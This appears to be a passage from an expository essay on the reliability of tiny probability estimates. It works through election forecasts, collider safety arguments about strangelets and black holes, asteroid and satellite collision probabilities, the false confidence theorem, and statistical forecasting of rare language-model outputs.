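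FiveThirtyEight largely agrees and gives correlated errors as the main reason its forecast differed, but it rejects Linzer's description of the errors as massive. The national polls missed by about two points, the average since 1972. Midwestern polls missed by four to six points. Even so, if Clinton had done two points better everywhere, the candidate leading in the polls would have won in 49 of the 50 states. Neither account supports treating Trump's victory as a one-in-a-hundred event.

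### What one upset can prove

Defenders of the forecasters replied that an unlikely result doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) points out that well-calibrated 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. By the same logic, 99% forecasts should fail once in a hundred, and Wang could have been unlucky.

The reply is right, but it doesn't make the forecasts equally good. Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under one that gave Clinton a 99% chance. A reader who had trusted Princeton's 99% over FiveThirtyEight's figure by ten to one should then have favoured FiveThirtyEight's by about three to one. The victory was only about four times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's revised 93%. Princeton may therefore have just been unlucky, but a bank that has any doubt at all about its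 curve can't explain a 25-sigma day as bad luck.

If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured Princeton by only 1.4 to one. Reaching odds of 100 to one would take 14 such elections in a row, which is more than half a century. The size of the polling error is more useful evidence than who won, because under a model with a typical error of half a point, a four-point miss should almost never happen.

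The 50 state results in an election are weaker evidence about a forecast than 50 independent results would be. After the 2020 election, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, checked how many states fell within their forecast's 95% ranges. The coverage was fairly good, but they attributed that to luck. All 50 states would have fallen inside the ranges if Joe Biden had done slightly better, and many would have fallen outside if he had done slightly worse. Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) describes counting the wrongly called states as probably the weakest test of a model. A stronger test would compare the probability each model gave to the whole pattern of state results, including the chance that the state forecasts would all miss in the same direction.

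## Disaster at particle colliders

Physicists have had to calculate the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth for each of two particle colliders. Unlike election forecasters, who learn the result within a day or so, they could not learn from such a disaster that they had misjudged the risk, because nobody would survive it. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons and lead nuclei at much higher energies.

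### Three feared disasters

The most destructive possibility is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and probably leave nothing alive.

*Strangelets* are hypothetical lumps of matter that would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would surround itself with electrons, as a nucleus does. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

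*Microscopic black holes* can't form at the LHC if Einstein's theory of gravity holds at very short distances, because gravity between particles would be far too weak. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at those distances for the LHC to make black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly, but a stable one that came to rest inside the Earth might slowly consume it.

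Nobody drew up the list of possible collider disasters in advance. In 1999 a reader wrote to Scientific American about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied, and added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets (quoted in *The Black Hole Case*, 2009). In 2001, when the LHC was already under construction, two teams of theorists showed that it could produce black holes under certain assumptions (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*).

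### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them collide with more energy than any accelerator can reach. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to argue that colliders wouldn't trigger vacuum decay, because if such collisions could, natural ones would already have done so. CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), compares the number of collisions. About 10^17 proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, enough to repeat the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. Cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe have repeated it about 10^31 times.

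The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete because the products of the two kinds of collision can move at very different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus, so the products continue at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may be almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, and a fast, neutral black hole would pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one might stay inside it.

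Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays as a natural equivalent of a collider. They cautiously assumed that only nuclei as heavy as lead can produce strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and blow them up.

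Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and his colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets on average. A galaxy of 2.5 × 10^10 stars, over ten billion years, would then lose about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year. Astronomers observe about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. So

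2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p < 0.0025, which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹

RHIC was to make 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10^-9 a year, or one in 500 million.

The limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If stars took much longer than planets to turn into strange matter, the limit would be 100 times weaker. For lead collisions at the LHC, which have about 30 times RHIC's energy, it would be about 53,000 times weaker, or roughly one in 10,000 a year. This is because cosmic rays of that energy are scarce. Dar and colleagues advised finding a better argument before the LHC ran. They noted that if iron nuclei make strangelets as readily as lead nuclei do, the limit tightens by a factor of about 10^11, since iron is much more common in cosmic rays.

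Ellis and colleagues had a better argument by 2008. A strangelet would fall apart at tens of billions of degrees, and collisions between heavy nuclei reach more than a trillion. They compared making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC had by then measured which particles come out of such collisions, and the proportions fitted a simple model of a very hot gas. The data also showed that protons and neutrons, the raw material for a strangelet, are spread more thinly at higher energies, so the LHC should be even less likely than RHIC to make one.

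### A limit of 120 expected deaths

Dar and his colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent" and said RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that if the true risk were at the limit, running RHIC for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion. He did the same with the limits in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), which Brookhaven had relied on. That review used the survival of the Moon instead of supernova counts.

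| Limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths if the risk is at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

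In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the limit on the risk in the most cautious case was weaker, about one in 10,000, and the reviewers called it a comfortable margin. Kent suspects a slip in reasoning. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been e^-10,000, so the Moon's survival all but rules that case out. But if disaster at RHIC had a chance of one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the reassurance and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They still held that well-established physics firmly excluded the disasters.

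Kent stresses that these are limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. He objects to treating the limits as sufficient by themselves. RHIC would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he argues that a risk to everybody with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. British rules for nuclear waste aim to keep the risk of killing about five people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole population gives a maximum acceptable risk of 10^-15 a year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10^-22. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But he needed some way to account for how many people would die, and a limit of one in 50 million sounds reassuring mainly because people are used to hearing such odds about a single life.

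### Evidence that only survivors can see

Some of these limits also relied on the Earth's survival so far. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would find no such disaster in their past.

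For strangelets and black holes, physicists can avoid the problem by looking at objects whose destruction wouldn't have killed us, such as the other planets and very old stars. The supernova argument also avoids it, because people could watch a distant star explode. The Moon is less suitable, since its destruction might have ended life on Earth. Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see that it had destroyed somewhere else before it reached them.

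Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. Suppose vacuum decay destroys any given region once in τ years on average. If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find should follow

f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ, the average time before a catastrophe destroys a given region, were 1.1 billion years, a region would be about 40 times as likely to survive the first 5 billion years as the first 9.1 billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that an observer would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, natural collisions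 of the dangerous kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, which limits the annual probability of a catastrophe caused by accelerators to 10^-12.

Ord and colleagues present Tegmark and Bostrom's argument as a repair to a flawed one that RHIC had relied on for five years of operation. But in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that a planet's formation date usually provides no information about the rate of catastrophes. If an old planet and a young one each need 4.6 billion years to produce observers, and both face the same constant risk, they are equally likely to last that long. The exponential factor belongs in the formula only if a catastrophe can also prevent future planets from forming, which a passing strangelet or asteroid can't do.

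Earth's formation date can limit the rate of vacuum decay, because vacuum decay leaves nowhere for a planet to form. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the date for that case alone. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on the Brookhaven review's more cautious assumptions, natural disasters would outnumber artificial ones by only ten to one. This weakens the limit from 10^-12 to 10^-10 a year, so using 10^-12 requires being almost certain that the cautious assumptions are false.

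### Thirty steps and their errors

Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit. Ord and colleagues suppose that each step has only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error in the calculation or the model:

P(not A) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

A 0.3% chance of failure is more than a million times the limit itself. Even if the chance of disaster given such an error were one in a million, the failure term would be 3 × 10^-9 a year, which is already above the limit of 2 × 10^-9. (An error in this argument wouldn't bring disaster close, because the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets don't exist would remain.)

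Ord and his colleagues had no figures for errors in risk assessments, so they collected error rates from other fields:

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, share retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Hospital drug doses | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
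| Spreadsheets in everyday use | about 88% |

These figures date from 2008 or earlier and are hard to apply to physics. Ord and his colleagues accept that physicists may make fewer mistakes than nurses or doctors, but doubt that the difference is many orders of magnitude. Most of the errors in published statistics came from rounding or copying, and few errors that small would matter to a safety argument with a wide margin. Retractions, by contrast, undercount errors because they include only flaws that someone noticed and thought serious.

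The papers on collider risk are a smaller but more relevant sample. The traditional cosmic-ray argument had a gap concerning slow strangelets. The Brookhaven review misjudged its own limits, the argument from survival did not account for observer selection, and the proposed correction drew an objection that Kent called fundamental. Kent also made mistakes. In 2015 he reported that his published paper had mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven figures. His note on the correction seems to contain another error, since it multiplies one in 10,000 by 0.36788 and gives one in 36,788 instead of one in 27,183.

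Given this record, it is hard to put the chance of a significant flaw in a new collider argument as low as one in 10,000. However, none of the flaws hid a real danger. They mostly made the limits weaker than claimed, which is much less serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because this sample, like the one of bomb calculations, could not include a fatal flaw.

### Three arguments against black holes

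*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), the main study of LHC black holes, has three layers of argument, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes evaporate by giving off radiation. No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this, but theorists have derived it in several different ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect black holes to decay, because an object decays unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law would protect a black hole made from ordinary particles. Such a black hole should last about 10^-27 seconds.

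Suppose the black holes are stable and do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them are charged. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun if they were heavier, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge. But it would do that by a quantum process very similar to evaporation, so whatever prevented evaporation would probably prevent this too.

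Giddings and Mangano then assume that the black holes are stable and neutral anyway, and calculate how fast they would grow. If spacetime has eight or more dimensions, a black hole would take about 100 billion years or longer to threaten the Earth. With seven dimensions it would take at least 6 billion years, longer than the roughly 5 billion the Sun has left. With six it might take only tens of thousands of years. In that case, though, cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. The black holes would have consumed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

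Where the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in a white dwarf. A black hole could threaten the Earth within the Sun's lifetime only if gravity stayed unusually strong out to about 20 nanometres. The white dwarf evidence rules out any range beyond about 1.5 nanometres, which is about 13 times shorter than a dangerous black hole would need.

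The probability that all three layers fail is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the failures of the three arguments. If each has a 1% chance of failing whatever happens to the others, the product is one in a million. If the failure of the first raises the other two chances to 20% each, it is one in 2,500. Stacking arguments is like adding pumps to a reactor, because it helps only as far as the failures have separate causes.

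In this respect the study is better than most, because its third layer relies on the behaviour of ordinary matter and the ages of stars, which don't depend on what happens inside a black hole. The link between the first two layers helps, since the flaw that would stop the black holes from evaporating would probably also keep them charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun is already evidence that charged ones are safe.

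The same two people wrote all three arguments, and one of them, Mangano, was also an author of CERN's safety report. John Ellis, another author of the report, told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and called them a "foregone conclusion", according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. People are less likely to notice a mistake that leads to the answer they expect, so Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a second team to argue that the experiment is dangerous. Kent adds that theoretical and observational arguments are never fully independent, because physicists need theory to interpret the observations.

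### The chance of disaster if the arguments fail

Ord and his colleagues then ask what a person must believe to accept the LHC. Suppose she will tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people:

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000

If the LHC's safety case has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw can be at most 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" (2008) calls assuming a lower figure overly bold without a substantive argument, and concludes that the LHC needed further study before it ran.

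The formula can't supply a value for P(X|not A), and critics can object that nobody knows this value, so the formula only replaces one unknown with another. But anyone who uses a safety report's conclusion as their overall probability has already assumed that P(not A) × P(X|not A) is negligible, and it is better to make that assumption openly.

For strangelets, Kent lists three unlikely conditions for disaster: strange matter must be stable, negatively charged strangelets must be stable, and the collider must be able to make them. He thinks the remaining steps to disaster would be plausible if these held. Someone who gives each condition a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold and that the safety case is flawed, gets a 0.1% chance that all three hold, which is just below the limit. Most physicists would consider 10% far too high, but the flaw might be in the theory that makes the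 conditions seem unlikely. The limit also depends on how many expected deaths the person would accept. If they would accept only one, the limit falls to about one in 650,000, and 0.1% is far above it.

Another objection is that the method forbids everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any argument that it won't has some chance of being wrong. Ord and his colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, and defenders of colliders can use part of it. Kent acknowledges that an experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, a chance that would be lost if the experiment didn't go ahead. But the risks don't cancel as neatly here, because physicists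 have described specific ways in which a collider might do harm and can describe the discovery only vaguely.

The method's own argument may also be flawed, but even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right can't ignore it. For the LHC, the highest P(X|not A) she can accept rises from 0.15% to 1.5%, and she still needs a reason to think the actual value is lower.

### After years of collisions

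The LHC made its first collisions in 2009, and the Earth has survived. This is weak evidence of safety, partly because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Even ignoring that, by the rule of three, 15 safe years are consistent with a risk as high as 20% a year. A slow disaster would also not be visible yet, because a black hole that takes tens of thousands of years to grow would still be microscopic.

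The detectors' records are more useful, since physicists would have lived to see a harmless black hole evaporate into a spray of particles. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that they have so far found neither black holes nor any sign of large extra dimensions. That makes it less likely that gravity becomes strong at the LHC's energies, which every black-hole disaster there requires. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues planned a check that didn't depend on survival either. The first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for an initial test of the hot-gas model, and the LHC was due to make billions of such collisions a year, so if the model had been badly wrong, physicists could have found out after taking a tiny fraction of the risk.

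Gravity might still become strong just above the energies that the LHC can reach, and physicists hope to build a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for such a collider, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars. Cosmic rays collide with that much energy, but much less often than at the LHC's energy, so the LHC's margin of safety doesn't automatically apply to the new collider.

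## Asteroid impacts, satellite collisions and rare language-model outputs

Astronomers who calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth have an advantage over the collider physicists, because they can use each new observation of the asteroid to test their last forecast, usually years before the possible impact. Satellite operators and the companies that run language models can also test their small probabilities against later data, though less thoroughly.

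### From an orbit to an impact probability

Six numbers fix an asteroid's orbit, three for its position at some moment and three for its velocity. Astronomers measure where it appears in the sky at various times, and a computer finds the six numbers that minimize

Q = Σ (observed position − predicted position)² / σ²

where σ is the typical error of a measurement. Because the measurements aren't exact, many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. They form a cloud around the best fit, which astronomers usually describe with a six-dimensional normal curve.

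The simplest way to get an impact probability is to draw orbits at random from this cloud, follow each "virtual asteroid" into the future, and count the hits. If 310 out of 10,000 hit the Earth, the probability is 3.1%. To estimate a probability of one in a million, though, the computer would have to follow several million virtual asteroids.

Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, describe a shortcut, which they built into a system called Sentry-II at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The program follows 10,000 virtual asteroids for 100 years and notes which ones come within 15 million kilometres of the Earth. Starting from those, it treats an impact as one more observation and searches for an orbit that fits both the impact and the real data. If it finds one, it draws 100,000 more orbits from the same small region, where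 hits are common, and corrects for having looked there:

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ w

N is the number of orbits drawn, and the sum covers only those that hit. The weight w is an orbit's probability density in the original cloud divided by its density in the distribution the program draws from. If the program draws orbits from a region 1,000 times as often as it would from the original cloud, each hit there counts as a thousandth of a hit.

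The program can miss a route to impact if none of the first 10,000 virtual asteroids comes near the Earth on that route. Roa and his colleagues calculated that the program should find 99% of the routes that have a probability of three in 10 million, about 80% of those at one in 10 million, and fewer than 20% of those at one in 100 million. A search that finds nothing therefore can't by itself support an impact probability as low as one in a billion. Few risk assessments quantify their completeness uncertainty this way.

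Roa and colleagues also compared the shortcut with plain counting of 10 million virtual asteroids. For the asteroid 2000 SB45, both methods gave a probability of 2.6 in 100,000 for an impact in October 2084. The calculation was harder for some asteroids, such as 2012 HG2, which makes slow passes by both the Earth and Mars. The laboratory's older system had overestimated its main impact probabilities by about a factor of two. These comparisons test the calculation but not the model, because every method starts from the same observations and the same assumptions about their errors, which can be tested only against the asteroid's actual path.

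### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. Its orbit would bring it close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chance of an impact reached 1.3% on 27 January 2025. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* gives 3.1% on 18 February, 1.5% the next day and 0.004% on 24 February. The European Space Agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8%, and the results from different centres stayed close together throughout. By 8 March the centres had ruled out an impact with the Earth in 2032.

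The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, estimated at about 4% after more observations in May 2025. By then, only the James Webb Space Telescope could see the asteroid. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the telescope's observations in February 2026, that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

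Their figures are enough to recalculate the 4%. Along the line that matters most, the old forecast put the asteroid 269,000 kilometres from a reference point, with a standard deviation of 23,000. To hit the Moon, it would have to pass between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres from that point. A normal distribution gives this a probability of 4.2%, close to the 4.3% that NASA (2026) had published. The new forecast is 280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720. It differs from the old forecast by half the old standard deviation, which is well within the old forecast's estimated error.

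The nearest orbit that hits the Moon is now 28 standard deviations away. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an impact is about one in 10^171, even smaller than the figure for Goldman Sachs's 25-sigma days. That is not a reasonable overall probability, because the stated error could be wrong. If the true error were ten times the stated one, the impact zone would be less than three standard deviations away, and the chance of hitting it would be about one in 550. If there is one chance in 1,000 of an error that large, the overall probability is about one in 550,000.

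Even a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong may be too high. Three groups of de Wit's co-authors measured the asteroid's position separately and agreed closely. They used the same images and star catalogue, so they could share an error, but the asteroid was also where it was expected to be from earlier observations. The team found that the push of sunlight on the asteroid would add only about 5% to the uncertainty. Telescopes on the ground should be able to see it again in 2028.

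### Why the figure often rises first

ESA explained during the scare that as the region of possible asteroid positions shrinks, the Earth fills a larger fraction of it. The probability of impact keeps rising until the region no longer includes the Earth.

A simplified calculation in one dimension shows the effect. Let d be the predicted miss distance, r the radius of the target and s the standard deviation of the prediction. Then

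P = Φ((d + r)/s) − Φ((d − r)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z. Take a target 13,000 kilometres wide, roughly the size of the Earth, and a predicted miss of 100,000 kilometres that stays the same while the data improve:

| Standard deviation of the prediction | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 300,000 km | 1.6% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
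| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

For a small target, the probability of impact peaks when the standard deviation equals the predicted miss distance. In practice, the predicted miss distance also changes with each observation. If the asteroid is going to hit, that distance shrinks along with the standard deviation, and the probability climbs towards 100%.

ESA called the rise "an expected result", which is slightly misleading. If astronomers expect tomorrow's probability to be higher on average, they should raise today's. A probability can still be likely to rise when its expected change is zero. For example, if a 1% probability has an 80% chance of rising to 1.25% and a 20% chance of falling to zero, it will probably rise, but its average value tomorrow is still 1%.

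Astronomers can use the same reasoning to check their calibration without waiting for impacts. At most a third of the asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact should later reach 3%. If more did, and 3% of those hit, then more than 1% of the original group would hit. A few dozen asteroids that reach 1% could be enough to reveal a serious error in the method.

An asteroid can fade from view before astronomers have refined its impact probability. de Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical asteroid about 10 metres across on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its impact probability was still above 1%. Without the Webb telescope, astronomers would have had only a small probability that reflected missing data as much as the asteroid's path.

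### When worse data make satellites look safer

From the middle row of the table upwards, the data get worse. As the standard deviation grows from 100,000 to a million kilometres, the chance of impact falls from 3.1% to 0.5%, even though the asteroid's path is the same. Satellite engineers call this *probability dilution*.

Operators track satellites and pieces of debris and calculate the chance that two of them will collide. If the chance is high enough, they move a satellite out of the way. Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. By the same formula, the chance of a collision is 95% if the tracking error is 5 metres, 8% if it is 100 metres, and 0.8% if it is a kilometre. (Real tracking has to allow for errors in at least two dimensions, which would reduce the last figure to about one in 20,000.)

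An operator who moves a satellite only when the calculated chance of a collision exceeds 1% would never move one using the kilometre-error data, because the chance calculated from those data cannot exceed 0.8%. Less accurate tracking equipment would therefore end the alarms without making a collision less likely.

### The false confidence theorem

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson used this problem to introduce the false confidence theorem. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, quotes and explains their paper. The theorem covers any method in which the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to one. For any level of confidence short of certainty, say 99%, and any frequency short of always, say 99 times in 100, there is some false statement to which such a method gives at least that much confidence at least that often.

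Suppose the two satellites are on a collision course and the operator has the kilometre-error data. Whether the tracking indicates a direct hit or a three-kilometre miss, the calculated chance of a collision never exceeds 0.8%, so the operator always assigns a probability of at least 99.2% to the false statement that they will miss. With an error of 100 kilometres, that probability would be at least 99.992%.

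Several readers of the post found nothing paradoxical in this. One compared the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain the bullet would land outside that circle, and they would have been wrong. Another pointed out that a person who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still safely predict that he won't win.

This reply is right about the probabilities. If miss distances of up to a few kilometres are about equally common, about eight in 1,000 encounters that look like direct hits on the kilometre-error data will end in a collision. The 99.2% probability of a miss is well calibrated over all such encounters, although it is misleading in every one that ends in a collision. The mistake is in the operator's rule, because a 0.8% chance of losing two satellites might well justify moving one of them, or at least tracking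 them better.

Another reply is that noisy new data don't reassure an operator who remembers the earlier data. If a good sensor shows two satellites converging and then starts to fail, the operator still has the good readings, and the bad ones add little. Dilution misleads people mainly when they have only poor data or see only the final probability. A 99.9% probability of no collision can come from a precise measurement of a near miss or an imprecise measurement of a direct hit. The operator can relax in the first case but needs better data in the second.

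Balch and his colleagues propose a rule that doesn't use the collision probability. The operator draws a region around each satellite that has a known chance, α, of failing to contain it, and manoeuvres whenever the two regions overlap. Over many encounters, the collision rate is at most 2α. If each region fails once in 2,000 times, the rate is at most one in 1,000.

The rule leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. If it requires the operator to act on every approach closer than three kilometres, and miss distances are evenly spread, only about one manoeuvre in 300 prevents a collision. One commenter described this as a consequence of having poor data. He also warned that some manoeuvres might cause collisions, but another replied that a large enough manoeuvre would avoid this.

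The post draws a broader lesson, that "uncertainty is not evidence". Someone who knows little about a subject may call any estimate below 10% overconfident, but the true frequency could be one in a million, and the person's ignorance doesn't raise it. The warning also applies to the formula for a fallible argument, since a guess at P(X|not A) often comes from ignorance. A reader who can't say how the disaster could happen if the argument is flawed shouldn't treat a guess of 10% as a finding.

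When people know little about a case, their estimates move towards whatever seems typical, which can be too high or too low. People who haven't studied a trial tend to give middling figures for a yes-or-no question such as whether the defendant is guilty. With little information about a particular pair of satellites, the estimated probability of a collision is near zero, because space is large and satellites are small. That is reasonable for a pair chosen at random, but operators usually worry about a pair because something has already suggested that it is dangerous.

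### Rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same query can produce different outputs. A company might test a new model on a few thousand queries and then receive billions a day from the public. Even if the tests produced no harmful outputs, the company could still expect some after release. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a harmful output are compatible with a harmful-output rate as high as three in 1,000.

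In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a certain kind of output, even if that output never appears during the test. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For a broader kind of output, they run the same query a hundred times or more and count how often it appears. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

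They then look only at the queries with the highest probabilities. Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and the share of queries that exceed a high score should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of queries above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and his colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, fit a and b to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

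In effect, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^-6 among 100 queries and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step:

| Number of queries | Highest probability of the output for any query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
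| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated large sets of queries, fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared its predictions with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

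They also tried fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which makes the forecast depend more on ordinary queries than on extreme ones. As with market losses, a curve that described ordinary cases well could be badly wrong about extreme ones. The bell curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. When they forecast how many queries would exceed a given probability, the bell curve was wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more on average, and the straight line by a factor of six or seven.

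A smaller experiment counted outputs over repeated runs, which is closer to what a company wants to know. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether any query would have more than an even chance of producing the output.

These tests covered increases of up to about a thousandfold. Jones and his colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, since the scale is logarithmic. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked the line over that range. The fit also depends on just ten queries, and a small test may not reach the point where the curve becomes straight.

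The other assumption is that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when queries change, but they note that people seeking harmful outputs may adapt to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it. Suppose the line correctly gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful output for a typical query. If one query in 1,000 is of a new kind with a one-in-10,000 chance, the overall rate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the forecast. More testing on the old kind of query would not reveal this. Companies can reduce the problem by testing on recent queries from real users and updating the forecast as new ones arrive.

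### How far the checks reach

Astronomers have the strongest grounds for their tiny probabilities, because they calculate them with the same theory of gravity that gives the large ones. An asteroid with a 4% chance of hitting the Moon and one with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth follow the same equations, so success with common forecasts is evidence about rare ones. The same reasoning applies to a lottery machine. Jones and his colleagues have many comparable trials and have checked their forecasts on new data, but they have no equally well-tested theory to show that the line continues or that next year's queries will follow it. Their method can support forecasts somewhat beyond the tested range, with an allowance for large errors, but it cannot support an assurance that a probability is as low as one in a billion.

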